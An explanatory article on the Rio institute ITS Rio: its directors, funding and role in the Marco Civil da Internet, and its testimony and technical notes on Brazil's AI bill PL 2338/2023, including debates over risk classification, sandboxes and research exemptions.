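# ITS Rio's leadership and its role in Brazil's AI regulation debate

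## ITS Rio, its directors and Brazil's AI bill

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is a Brazilian non-profit research institute that works on law, technology and public policy. Three legal scholars, Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Sérgio Branco, founded it in 2013. Lemos and Souza contributed to the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law setting out internet users' rights and the duties of internet companies. Both have since argued publicly about PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies.

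According to its mission statement, *Keep the Internet Open*, ITS Rio studies the legal, social, economic and cultural sides of technology and campaigns for policies that protect privacy, freedom of expression and access to knowledge.

### Origins at the Getulio Vargas Foundation

The founders began working together about ten years before the institute, at first at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a private university and research institution. According to Mozilla's *Board/RonaldoLemos*, a biography from Lemos's time on the Mozilla Foundation's board, he co-founded FGV's law school in Rio in 2002 and set up its Center for Technology and Society in 2003. He directed the center until 2013, when Nelson Jobim, a former Supreme Court justice, took over. Branco taught civil law and intellectual property at the same school from 2006 to 2013, according to the University of Geneva's profile page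 *Sérgio Branco*.

In ITS Rio's *Relatório Anual 2016* (2017), Souza also dated the group's first joint work to 2003. That work was on copyright, particularly Creative Commons licences, which let authors give others permission in advance to reuse their work. Lemos wrote in the same report that the institute had consolidated and widened more than ten years of its founders' work. He and Branco both gave up their FGV posts in 2013, the year ITS Rio opened, so its opening looks more like an existing group moving to a new institution than a new start.

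All three men signed that annual report as "founder and director". Some later biographies call Lemos "the founder", which is shorthand.

The institute grew quickly. The annual report lists 23 team members, 21 public talks by the end of 2015 and more than 30 publications. Some of the institute's work was adversarial. In June 2015, when the telecoms regulator Anatel was considering whether to cut off uncertified mobile phones, ITS Rio and the digital rights group Access Now filed a study arguing that the measure would be disproportionate and would hit poorer users hardest. Anatel replied that it was still studying the matter and would warn users before it acted. Lemos already listed machine learning as a subject for 2016. More recently, ITS Rio published a design for a Brazilian "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute".

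### Who has led it

ITS Rio has several directors, so a "director" there is not necessarily the head of the organisation. Fabro Steibel, a communications scholar, has been executive director since October 2013, according to The Org's directory entry *Fabro Steibel*, the only source for that starting date. The World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel* page, which carries a 2026 date, still lists him in that post. The World Economic Forum also lists Souza as director.

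Lemos's title at ITS Rio has changed. GovTech Brasil's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a conference biography from 2018, lists him as a co-founder and director. The World Economic Forum's *Ronaldo Lemos* page, dated 2026, lists him as chief scientific officer, and Platform.coop gives nearly the same title. Senate staff still listed him as director in September 2024 in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, so the change may have been gradual, or outsiders may have been slow to notice it.

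| Name | Post | Years on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronaldo Lemos | Founder and director | 2016 to 2024 | ITS Rio; Senado Federal |
| Ronaldo Lemos | Chief scientific officer | 2026 | World Economic Forum |
| Carlos Affonso Souza | Founder and director | 2016 to 2026 | ITS Rio; World Economic Forum |
| Sérgio Branco | Founder and director | 2016; also director in an undated profile | ITS Rio; University of Geneva |
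| Fabro Steibel | Executive director | 2013 to 2026 | The Org; World Economic Forum |

### Posts outside the institute

*ITS*, a description by its partner Columbia Global Centers, presents ITS Rio as a hub for professors and researchers who also belong to other institutions. A few of the directors' other posts matter more to the AI debate than their university chairs.

Lemos and Souza are partners in Rennó Penteado, a law firm that specialises in technology. The World Economic Forum also lists Lemos as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, and of Spotify's Safety Advisory Council. He writes a weekly column for Folha de S.Paulo, one of the country's most influential newspapers. Souza teaches at the State University of Rio de Janeiro and writes a column for the news portal UOL, according to RioMarket's speaker biography, *Carlos Affonso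 Souza*. He has also worked as a consultant for the Brazilian Internet Association (Abranet), a trade group.

Outside ITS Rio, Steibel is a member of the data protection council of the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, according to *Fabro Boaz Steibel*, an entry in the Brazilian research database BrCris. The Senate's bill would make the ANPD responsible for coordinating AI oversight.

The same person can therefore comment on the same bill in three or four capacities. Readers need to know which one applies, especially because ITS Rio's rules let members disagree with one another in public. This does not prove that a client, a platform or an agency has shaped anything the institute has published. ITS Rio's website also lists articles under Lemos's and Souza's names, so a signed column is weak evidence of the institute's position even when it appears there. A document in the institute's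 own name is much better evidence, and testimony falls somewhere in between. When Lemos spoke at a Senate hearing on self-regulation and good practice on 4 September 2024, the Senado Federal identified him only by his ITS Rio post.

### Money

ITS Rio only partly discloses its funders. The last page of its annual report lists 40 "funders and partners", including Google Brasil, Facebook, the online marketplace Mercado Livre, the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the World Bank and a number of universities and campaign groups. The list gives no amounts and does not separate those who paid from those who only collaborated, so it shows little more than that Google and Facebook had some relationship with the institute in its first years.

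*ITS’s Guidelines and Independence* (2017) bars any funder from providing more than 20% of ITS Rio's budget and bars supporters from interfering in projects or their results. An unpaid board appoints the officers, and an international firm audits the accounts every year. The institute also reports that a significant and growing share of its income comes from its courses.

The 20% rule limits dependence on any single company. It would not stop five companies from one industry from supplying the whole budget, and it does not cover what directors earn elsewhere.

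Actual sums are available from one funder. Luminate's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant*, a page from a philanthropic organisation's grants database, has three entries:

- US$575,000 over 24 months from 2017, for work that included blockchain, open data and algorithmic accountability
- US$900,000 over 36 months from 2019, for work on democracy, disinformation and, again, algorithmic accountability
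- US$80,000 in 2021

The second grant comes to US$300,000 a year if Luminate paid it out evenly. If the 20% cap applied to each year's budget and ITS Rio kept to it, a rough estimate of the institute's annual budget at the time is at least US$1.5 million. The foundation was paying for work on the accountability of algorithms several years before the AI bill existed.

### How the bill came about

PL 2338/2023 began with a Commission of Jurists, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco appointed in 2022 to write a new AI text that would replace the bills then before the Senate. Pacheco introduced the result as his own bill in May 2023. *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), by the law firm Campos Thomaz, describes the bill as largely inspired by European legislation. Article 1 of the version Pacheco introduced, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, gives its aims as protecting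 fundamental rights and ensuring safe and reliable systems.

A temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, then took over. The Senate created it on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request, according to the report by Senator Eduardo Gomes, its rapporteur (the member who drafts the report and the text that a committee or chamber votes on). The CTIA considered PL 2338/2023 and seven other AI bills, the oldest from 2019.

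Gomes rewrote the text repeatedly, filing new versions on four dates between July and December 2024 alone, while senators' amendments reached number 198. A criticism of the 2023 draft, or even of the July 2024 one, may therefore concern a clause that the Senate later changed.

### What the Senate passed

The bill regulates AI according to risk, so the duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Press accounts disagree about how many risk levels it has. Tersandro Vilela, a journalist, counted four (excessive, high, medium and low), while the news outlet Brasil de Fato described three. The bill's text is a better guide. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, sets the text that the Chamber received beside the coalition's proposed changes. That text lists prohibited uses in Article 13 and high-risk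 uses in Article 14.

The bill prohibits uses of AI that it classes as **excessive risk**. These include autonomous weapons and social scoring by public authorities, where the state ranks people by their behaviour or personality and uses the score to decide, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way, who gets services or benefits.

Real-time biometric identification at a distance in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, is on the same list, but with four exceptions. Police may use it:

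- in a criminal investigation, with a judge's prior authorisation and subject to further conditions
- to look for victims and missing people, or when someone faces a grave and imminent threat
- when they catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison
- to recapture fugitives and carry out warrants and other court orders

Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that these exceptions make the ban meaningless, because they would legalise much of what Brazilian police forces already do. The last exception is broad, since carrying out warrants is everyday police work. The coalition's other complaint seems hard to answer: the bill does not assign the excepted uses to any risk level, so it is unclear which duties would apply to them.

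Several of the bans cover only systems built "with the purpose of" causing a given harm, such as producing child sexual abuse material. The coalition objects that purpose is difficult to prove and that a general image generator could produce such material without falling under the ban. The same article also requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, which only partly closes this gap.

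The bill permits **high-risk** uses with extra duties. These uses include systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law where individual liberties are at stake, but not tools for court administration. They also include biometric systems that try to recognise people's emotions.

The bill's lists of banned and high-risk systems nearly overlap on crime prediction. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending. Article 14 classifies systems as high-risk if administrative authorities use them to profile people and predict offences. A police force would struggle to tell from these two clauses which of its tools were legal. The coalition wants the uses covered by Article 14's clause banned as well.

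Anyone responsible for a high-risk system would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how the system could harm people's rights and how to reduce that harm. The bill would also require human oversight. Uses outside both lists would remain subject to general rules such as data protection law. Brasil de Fato also reported copyright provisions that would allow the use of protected works for research, journalism and education without the author's permission, if the source was legitimate and the use non-commercial.

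One of the larger changes since 2023 is that developers no longer have to classify the risk level of their own systems. The bill as Pacheco introduced it required them to, as Campos Thomaz explained at the time, but Article 12 of the Senate's final text makes it optional. A company that makes this preliminary assessment earns credit for good practice and can get priority when the authorities check its compliance. The coalition wants the assessment to be compulsory again. It points out that the bill already exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a compulsory check would not burden experiments. The incentives may well be enough for large companies with legal departments, but they are less likely to reach the firms that a compulsory check would help most, those that have never considered whether their products are high-risk.

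A new national system of regulators, coordinated by the ANPD, would handle oversight. Sector agencies would keep the lead in their own markets and settle the technical details there, while the ANPD would ensure that they all applied the law consistently. Regulators could also add uses to the high-risk list after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis.

The CTIA approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it five days later. Congresso em Foco reported in *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* that it was a voice vote, so there is no count of who was in favour. Congresso em Foco named three senators who spoke against the bill, while Senado Federal named four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

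## The Marco Civil da Internet and how it was written

The Marco Civil began as a response to a bill on computer crime. Senator Eduardo Azeredo had rewritten PL 84/1999, an older bill from the Chamber of Deputies. *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Steibel and Lemos, 2017), an account by three of ITS Rio's directors, says his version would have allowed up to four years in prison for people who bypassed the protections on a mobile phone or copied songs from a CD to another device. Another clause would have made it a crime to obtain or transfer data without the permission of its "legitimate holder". A browser copies every page it opens into memory, so opponents argued that visiting a website could become illegal.

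Opponents nicknamed the bill the "digital AI-5", after a decree the military dictatorship had used to restrict fundamental rights. Their petition had 160,000 signatures by December 2008, according to *Direito, democracia e cultura digital* (Brito Cruz, 2015), a master's dissertation that draws on interviews with the people who later ran the Marco Civil consultation.

### From an article to a government project

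In an article of 22 May 2007, Lemos, then at FGV, argued that Brazil needed a civil framework for the internet rather than a criminal one. The Portuguese for "civil framework", *marco civil*, became part of the law's name.

The article drew little notice at first, but the idea spread as the campaign against the Azeredo bill grew. At a hearing in the Chamber in November 2008, two deputies, the activist Sergio Amadeu, and a lawyer from the consumer group Idec spoke in favor of a civil law.

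In June 2009, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised the Azeredo crime bill at a free software forum in Porto Alegre and asked the Ministry of Justice to prepare a different law. Brito Cruz thinks the ministry also had a tactical motive for consulting the public, which was to unite the bill's opponents behind a rival text and draw attention away from the bill. If so, the tactic worked. The government's allies in Congress helped block the crime bill, which stalled until the Marco Civil arrived there.

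Later that year the ministry asked Lemos's Center for Technology and Society at FGV for help, and the two signed a technical cooperation agreement. Souza was the center's deputy coordinator. The center had enough researchers to advise on drafting, and no other Brazilian law school had one like it at the time.

### The consultation of 2009 and 2010

The ministry's IT staff estimated that a consultation website would take two and a half years to launch. Guilherme Almeida, chief of staff in the ministry's legislative affairs office, wanted one within weeks, so he set up a blog on CulturaDigital.br, a platform run by the Ministry of Culture.

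The first phase opened on 29 October 2009. Visitors commented on short texts about users' rights, the liability of intermediaries (companies that carry or host other people's content) and guidelines for government. Officials and the FGV team turned the comments into a draft bill. In the second phase, which ended on 30 May 2010, people commented on that draft article by article. Anyone could read the discussion, but only registered users could post.

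The comment counts below come from Souza and colleagues and the participant counts from Brito Cruz, who compiled them with a former ministry official.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over 45 days | 45 days, plus a one-week extension |
| Comments | Over 800 | About 1,200 |
| Citizens | 118 | 152 |
| Organisations | 15 | 35 |
| Brazilian diplomatic posts | None | 34 |

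The diplomatic posts only reported on other countries' laws, at the government's request. Apart from them, 254 citizens and 43 organisations took part, counting each participant once. That is a small group for a national law, though only about a quarter of Brazilian households had internet access at the time.

Participation was also uneven. Two users wrote about a third of the comments in the first phase (254) and about a quarter in the second (287). They do not seem to have controlled the outcome, however. Both were sceptical of almost any regulation, and Brito Cruz found that the ministry did not adopt their view. Less active users who argued in more depth had more influence.

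Companies mostly emailed their submissions, and organisations that used the website tended to post in the last few days, when others had little time to reply. Brito Cruz suspects that they posted late deliberately, but allows that they may have needed the time to agree on a position. Abranet, a consulting client of Souza's, was one of only seven organisations that took part in both phases.

Some comments led directly to changes in the text. For example, São Paulo's consumer protection agency pointed out that the Constitution pairs free enterprise with consumer protection. The draft mentioned only free enterprise, so the ministry added consumer protection.

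### How one article changed

The largest change concerned Article 20, on when a website is liable for what its users post. Suppose a patient accuses a doctor of malpractice online and the doctor considers the post defamatory. Under the first draft, no judge would need to be involved. The doctor could complain directly to the website, which could become liable if it did not remove the post within a reasonable time. The patient could then send a counter-notice accepting sole responsibility, and the website would have to restore the post.

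Two legal scholars led the argument over this rule. Marcel Leonardi objected that websites would delete almost anything that drew a complaint, because keeping it online brought them only risk. Marcelo Thompson, who wanted a stronger system of counter-notices, replied that requiring court orders would slow down removals and flood the courts. He argued that many people who posted unlawful content would not bother to defend it.

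Thompson's answer works only if people who write lawful posts reply. The draft was weak on this point because it required websites to keep a post blocked if they could not identify or find its author. Other people could send a counter-notice, but only if they took on responsibility for the post.

After about 25 days the ministry proposed the opposite rule. A website would be liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the content, so the doctor would have to convince a judge first. The ministry explained that commenters had raised well-founded concerns about constitutional rights. Ministério da Justiça's *Minuta de anteprojeto de lei para debate colaborativo* (2010) shows the two versions side by side.

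Souza and colleagues present the change as evidence that the debate was truly open. But Almeida told Brito Cruz that his team reversed the rule to see what people would say, because the experts had run out of arguments. The ministry kept the new rule, which became Article 19 of the final law.

### Three years in Congress

More than a year passed before the government sent the text to Congress in 2011 as PL 2126/2011. Dilma Rousseff had succeeded Lula as president, and some of her new ministers wanted to take a different direction.

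Alessandro Molon, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, held hearings in six cities with 62 speakers and reopened the text to online comments. The bill then went onto the Chamber's voting agenda at least six times without passing. The press blamed net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, which telecoms companies opposed.

Deputies had agreed to pass a much weaker version of the Azeredo bill, cut from 23 articles to four, but only after the Marco Civil. In November 2012, the Chamber broke the deal by passing the Azeredo bill first. Souza, still at FGV, said this made activists keener to get the Marco Civil passed.

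Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of mass surveillance by the United States broke the deadlock. Brazilian television reported that the targets included the highest levels of Brazil's government and the state oil company Petrobras. Rousseff then declared the Marco Civil urgent, so it would block most other business in the Chamber if deputies did not vote on it within 45 days.

The bill contained very little that would have stopped foreign spying, as both Brito Cruz and Souza and colleagues point out. But the urgency forced a settlement. Legislators added rules on personal data and left copyright for a separate law. They kept net neutrality and added a clause protecting new business models, which won over part of the industry. The government dropped a plan to make foreign companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Rousseff signed the law on 23 April 2014.

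### Whether Lemos originated the law

A wiki biography of Lemos describes him as the law's creator. It also states that he partnered with the Ministry of Justice in 2007 and drafted the first version of the bill himself after the consultation.

Outside accounts support Lemos's claim that the idea was his. Brito Cruz traces it to the 2007 article and quotes a study by Juliana Nolasco Ferreira that identifies Lemos as the proposal's "entrepreneur". The other two claims have less support. Brito Cruz dates FGV's work with the ministry to the second half of 2009. He says the two teams met often and shaped most of the text together, but the ministry alone settled the most controversial points. They started with material that included the Constitution and a set of principles from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a national body that helps govern the internet.

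Almeida called the FGV researchers "literally consultants" and insisted that the ministry never gave up its right to write the text. As an official, he had an obvious reason to stress his ministry's authority, but Brito Cruz also interviewed FGV researchers and found no significant disagreement about who did what. Brito Cruz is not a complete outsider, since he thanks both Lemos and Souza in his acknowledgements. If anything, that makes his account of their limited role more credible.

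Lemos told a Senate hearing on the AI bill in September 2024 that he had formulated the idea for the law, helped to run the consultation and worked for the law's approval in Congress, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *22ª* (2024). This claim is narrower than his biographer's and fits the other evidence well. Souza's individual contribution is harder to isolate because he was second in charge of an FGV team that included at least eight other researchers. Neither Branco nor Steibel is on Brito Cruz's list of the main participants.

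The Marco Civil was proposed, publicly debated and drafted while ITS Rio's founders were at FGV. The institute itself played no part in the consultation, which ended three years before it opened. By then, only the last stretch in Congress remained. ITS Rio later explained the law in work such as its 2015 book *Understanding Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights*.

### What the law requires

The law's net neutrality rule, in Article 9, bars internet providers from treating traffic differently because of its content, origin, destination or application. A provider cannot, for instance, slow down a rival video service to favour its own. The law left the exceptions to a presidential decree, which Rousseff issued in 2016.

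The law gave Brazil its first specific rules on collecting personal data online, including a requirement of express consent. Souza and colleagues criticise legislators for copying the consent rule from a draft data protection bill without its exceptions. Brazil did not pass a general data protection law until 2018.

The law also makes companies keep certain records of users' activity, which can help investigators identify a suspect. Record-keeping had been one of the most disputed subjects in the consultation, where one of the two most active users objected that storing everyone's records in advance treated innocent people as suspects.

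Under Article 19, a platform was generally liable for users' posts only if it ignored a court order to remove them. The rule did not cover copyright or intimate images published without consent. For those images, Article 21 made a platform liable if it ignored a notice from the victim.

Souza and colleagues defended the court-order rule on free speech grounds. They argued that without it, an industry of private takedown notices could lead platforms to remove posts that a judge would have found lawful. That danger is real, but the rule also forced victims of plainly illegal posts to go to court while the posts stayed online, and the platform risked nothing by waiting.

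### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

One of the two cases in which the Supreme Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional shows how the rule worked. A teacher had sued over an online community, and the courts ordered the platform to delete it and pay her compensation. The platform appealed against the compensation, arguing that it owed nothing because it had deleted the community once a court told it to. The Supreme Court decided both cases on 26 June 2025 by eight votes to three, according to its summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

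The ruling made the old exception the main rule. Artigo 19 (2025), a free expression group that shares the article's name, explains that platforms can now be liable if they ignore a notice about content connected with any crime or unlawful act. The court-order rule still applies to crimes against honour, such as defamation. The doctor in the earlier example would therefore still need a court order, but someone reporting a post that sells forged documents would not.

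For most illegal content, Brazil is now close to the rule that the ministry abandoned in May 2010. Leonardi's objection applies again, because a platform that receives a notice has to decide whether the post is illegal, and deleting it is the safer choice. Keeping the courts in charge of defamation limits the damage, because defamation complaints are the ones people are most likely to use to silence critics. The directors' argument about an industry of private notices also applies to the new rule, though they published it eight years before the ruling.

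The court took another year to settle the details. Coutinho reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* (2026) that on 17 June 2026 the court unanimously finished dealing with requests to clarify the ruling and gave platforms 60 days to adapt. The stricter rules can also apply to lawsuits already under way, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet* (2026).

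## What ITS Rio told the Senate about regulating AI by risk

ITS Rio advised the Senate on AI a year before PL 2338/2023 existed. On 13 May 2022, Souza spoke for the institute and the State University of Rio de Janeiro at a hearing of the Commission of Jurists, which drafted the bill. His panel covered codes of practice, impact assessments and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test a product under supervision and adapted rules.

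He mainly argued that not every new technology needs a new law and that regulators should have a set of tools to choose from for each sector, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He spent little time on sandboxes or codes, but he praised PL 21/2020, an earlier AI bill from the Chamber of Deputies, for a clause that encouraged sandboxes, impact analyses and self-regulation by sector. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, criticised the same bill for not providing for algorithmic impact assessments. Both views can be right, because the clause encouraged impact analysis without requiring it.

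Souza said impact reports should lead developers to change their tools and should not be abstract exercises. He also warned against importing systems designed for other countries, because they might not work on the cheaper devices many Brazilians use or might leave public agencies dependent on a supplier's knowledge.

Souza's main example was the São Paulo Metro, which wanted AI to predict when its tracks would need maintenance. No such product was on sale, so the Metro used a procurement procedure meant for technology that does not yet exist. It set up a multidisciplinary team to judge the results and a council of independent experts to advise on how to use the tool. He argued that the state shapes the AI market by buying technology as well as by regulating it.

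He appeared before the CTIA on 26 October 2023, this time as a consultant to Abranet. Most of his criticism in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) concerns the people and companies the bill describes. He disliked the term "person affected by artificial intelligence systems" because it made an everyday experience sound exceptional.

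Souza's more substantial objection was that the bill recognised only two kinds of AI company, suppliers and operators. If one company trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), a start-up turns it into a medical product and a hospital uses it, it is not obvious which of the three is the supplier. He also asked for better coordination between the branches of government and a fuller debate on copyright. He did not discuss risk grades, so his testimony does not show his view on them, let alone ITS Rio's.

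### The institute's alternative

Senator Gomes's office presented a substitute text for the bill on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio responded with a technical note dated 8 May, *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024). It proposed rebuilding the bill around three pillars: competition, risk control and support for innovation.

The competition pillar drew on work by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. ITS Rio warned that companies controlling the inputs for foundation models could shut out rivals, and that partnerships between the biggest companies could entrench their power. It wanted faster antitrust procedures and software to monitor AI markets. This part of the note is hard to read as lobbying for large technology companies.

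The request with the largest consequences came under risk control. ITS Rio asked the Senate to abandon risk grades fixed in advance. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

- Legislators should have evidence of how likely and how serious a harm is before they ban a use or call it high-risk, and the Senate had shown none.
- The text defined risk in at least three ways that could conflict: by the features of a use, by the area of use and by a company's place in the supply chain.
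- Each redraft had made the categories more fragmented, which suggested that legislators could not predict how people would understand the technology even in the near future.

ITS Rio proposed that each sector review its uses of AI at predictable intervals, then set risk grades and duties based on the evidence. It cited a ruling by the TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, which had warned that the two main AI bills could endanger innovation.

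The consumer group Idec (2024) sent comments on the same text on the same day. One of its objections, nearly the opposite of ITS Rio's, was that the text postponed the regulation of risk classification without naming the authority that would do it. A clause Idec quoted left it to a future system of regulators to regulate high-risk AI under a list of criteria, so the April text was less fixed than ITS Rio's criticism suggests. ITS Rio's alternative also has the gap that worried Idec, because it does not settle who would classify the risk of uses with no obvious sector regulator, such as recruitment software.

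Idec wanted credit scoring added to the high-risk criteria. It cited research on scoring algorithms at Serasa Experian, a major credit bureau, where the first three digits of a postcode had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived. Someone could lose access to credit because of their neighbours, even if the system never recorded their race. ITS Rio's demand for evidence before listing a use as high-risk is reasonable, but some evidence on credit scoring already existed.

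Azevedo and colleagues had made a stronger case for fixed rules in August 2023. They argued that some harms are too hard to prevent, reduce or compensate, so the law should ban the uses that cause them. The uses they wanted banned included predictive policing and facial recognition for public security. In one police trial in Wales, more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 facial recognition alerts pointed to an innocent person.

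They also objected that classifying predictive policing as high-risk would amount to approving it. But they wanted the regulator to be able to ban more uses later, so they did not expect legislators to foresee everything. ITS Rio's argument that technology is unpredictable works well against a list that only Congress can change, but is much weaker against an initial list that regulators can update.

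### Sandboxes, research and the cost of compliance

The April text allowed authorities to authorise sandboxes. ITS Rio wanted to require them to do so, with money and staff for at least one, and with priority for start-ups and other small firms. Its comparison with the EU AI Act is accurate on this point, since the article it quoted requires member states to ensure that their authorities create at least one AI sandbox. The institute also quoted the European rule that small firms normally get free access, but left this out of its own draft.

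Sandboxes would be small even if the law required them. ITS Rio cited an OECD warning that they are selective by nature because regulators have limited time and money. Giving small firms priority would help those that got a place, but the rest would still face the ordinary rules.

The institute's reading of the AI Act's research exemption is less reliable. The April text exempted testing, development and research that had not reached the market. ITS Rio objected that researchers would face the full rules as soon as their work went on sale, while Europe exempted scientific work even after that. But the European clause it quoted, Article 2(6), exempts only systems "developed and put into service" exclusively for scientific research and development. A university could use such a system in its own laboratory. If it sold the system to hospitals for treating patients, the exemption would no longer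 apply, because research would not be the only purpose.

ITS Rio also compared the Brazilian clause with the wrong part of the European law. The April text was much closer to Article 2(8), which deals with systems still in testing and not yet on the market. The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado cited that article at a later Senate hearing. Brazil did lack an equivalent of Article 2(6), but the gap was smaller than the institute described.

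Its proposed correction also had a drafting problem. It changed the exemption from research "not placed" on the market to research "placed" on the market, provided that the purpose stayed scientific. Read literally, this would have removed the exemption for work that had not yet reached the market, which was almost certainly not intended.

For the note's main figure on costs, ITS Rio cited the European law's impact assessment, writing that high-risk uses of AI consume 4 to 5% of "available investment". It gave no page reference and did not explain whether this meant a company's whole investment or only its spending on high-risk systems. The difference could be large for a company with one high-risk product among many.

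The institute used the figure to argue that regulation would push successful start-ups to sell themselves to large companies, which can spread the costs. A constant percentage does not support this argument, because the cost rises in proportion to investment. If every company paid 5%, one investing R$1 million would pay R$50,000 and one investing R$100 million would pay R$5 million. Small companies are at a disadvantage when part of the cost is fixed, for example if both companies need the same R$200,000 legal review. That is plausible, but the institute would need evidence of fixed costs to show it.

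### Lemos before the CTIA

Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, invited Lemos to the hearing of 4 September 2024. Pontes was the CTIA's vice-president and had his own proposal for measuring risk. The other speakers were Prado, Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership and Christina Aires of Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI).

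None of the other four represented consumers or a digital rights group. Aires said she agreed with everything the earlier speakers had said, according to Senado Federal's *22ª reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). That agreement is weak evidence of how much support Lemos's criticisms had outside the hearing.

Lemos said that far fewer people had taken part in the making of the AI bill than in that of the Marco Civil, and that even people who worked in technology did not know a bill was close to passing. Pontes had already defended the process in his opening remarks, saying that the committee had held more than ten hearings. The number of participants is not Lemos's best argument, because few people took part in the Marco Civil consultation.

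His complaint about transparency is more convincing. He said that the Senate had published the written submissions only after a freedom of information request, whereas anyone could read the Marco Civil discussion. ITS Rio had also complained in May that the Senate had not formally explained which suggestions it had accepted or why. Idec, which wanted stricter rules, also asked for wider participation, so these complaints were not just a way for the bill's critics to delay it.

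**The European model.** Lemos argued that Brazil was copying the EU and should write an original law, as it had with the Marco Civil. He cited Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the AI Act and had advised Brazilians not to copy it. Lemos seems to have objected mainly to which parts Brazil copied, since he also regretted that the bill left out Europe's measures to promote investment and competitiveness, and ITS Rio's own note had used the AI Act as a model for its amendments. Prado made this point more directly at the Senate hearing, saying that Brazil had perhaps imported European obligations without the exceptions.

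"Copying" is too strong a word for what the bill did. Marcela Mattiuzzo, of the competition and consumer law institute Ibrac, told the CTIA in 2023 that the bill gave people affected by AI specific rights, which she believed no other country had done. According to Senado Federal's transcript, she criticized the bill for making these rights the same whatever the level of risk.

Lemos compared the bill to a football team made up entirely of defenders because, he said, it dealt with risk but did little to train workers, prevent economic concentration or make Brazilian industry competitive. He suggested that Brazil sell renewable energy to data centres and join other countries to buy the inputs for training AI models, as it had done with vaccines.

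Cynthia Picolo, who co-wrote the Coalizão paper, had answered this kind of argument a year earlier. According to Senado Federal, she told the CTIA that creating opportunities was a job for public policy and that Brazil already had a national AI strategy for it. Her answer works for energy sales and joint purchasing, which the government could pursue without an AI law, but is weaker on competition, where regulators may need new legal powers.

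Lemos's last major criticism was that the Brazilian AI Plan, the government's programme for developing AI, promoted its use in health while the bill treated health as high-risk. He thought the resulting burden was excessive. The two policies do not have to conflict, since governments routinely fund medicines and also require safety tests. Lang had pointed out at the same hearing that the current Article 14 excluded uses from the high-risk category if they were not decisive for a result or decision. Lemos himself said that "all or a good part" of health applications would be high-risk, and the extent of the burden depends heavily on which it is.

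### How the approaches would treat a triage tool

If the law lists medical triage as high-risk, the supplier of software that ranks emergency patients by urgency and the hospital using it both know their duties before the software is used. But a broad entry in a fixed list, such as "health", could also cover software that only books appointments.

In 2023, Adriana Rollo, of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, gave the CTIA the harder example of a Brazilian start-up whose system read test results and medical reports to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. Rollo said the system carried "zero risk" but would count as high-risk merely because it belonged to the health sector. She was right that the sector alone is a poor guide to risk, but "zero" is too optimistic, because a misread report could leave an urgent patient waiting.

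Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the same hearing, wanted stricter rules only where AI replaces most or all of a human decision. This test could miss the triage tool. A nurse may formally make every decision but have no time to question the tool's ranking, so the tool could still determine who sees a doctor first, even if it only makes recommendations.

Under ITS Rio's approach, a health regulator would look at evidence on triage tools, such as how often they ranked urgent patients too low, whether staff corrected the mistakes and whether results were worse for some groups. It could then give triage a high risk grade and appointment booking a low one, and change either grade later. Separate grades are more precise than a single label for the whole sector.

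ITS Rio did not specify which duties would apply before the first review. If none did, the evidence about dangerous mistakes would come from the first patients harmed by them. The institute could have closed this gap by temporarily rating tools that affect urgent care as high-risk, but that would have brought back a risk category fixed in advance.

Pontes proposed a table, which he had filed as Amendment 1. It scored the probability and impact of a harm, each from 1 to 5, and listed contributing factors in separate columns. A commission of regulators, companies, researchers and civil society would revise it periodically. Pontes compared the method to risk management in civil aviation, according to Senado Federal.

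For the triage tool, missing a heart attack might score 2 for probability and 5 for impact. An appointment system that sends duplicate reminders might score 4 and 1. The table would separate these uses clearly, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. Aviation has long records of flights and accidents to estimate from, while a new AI tool may have almost none.

Estela Aranha, an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, defended strict duties for medical AI at the 2023 hearing. She pointed out that even the United States, which regulates more lightly, asks makers of medical devices about their training data, clinical performance and human oversight. She called such checks "the minimum", according to the Senado Federal transcript. Her example counters the claim that these duties are unusually harsh. It also supports ITS Rio's case, because the American regulator she cited, the Food and Drug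 Administration, is a sector agency.

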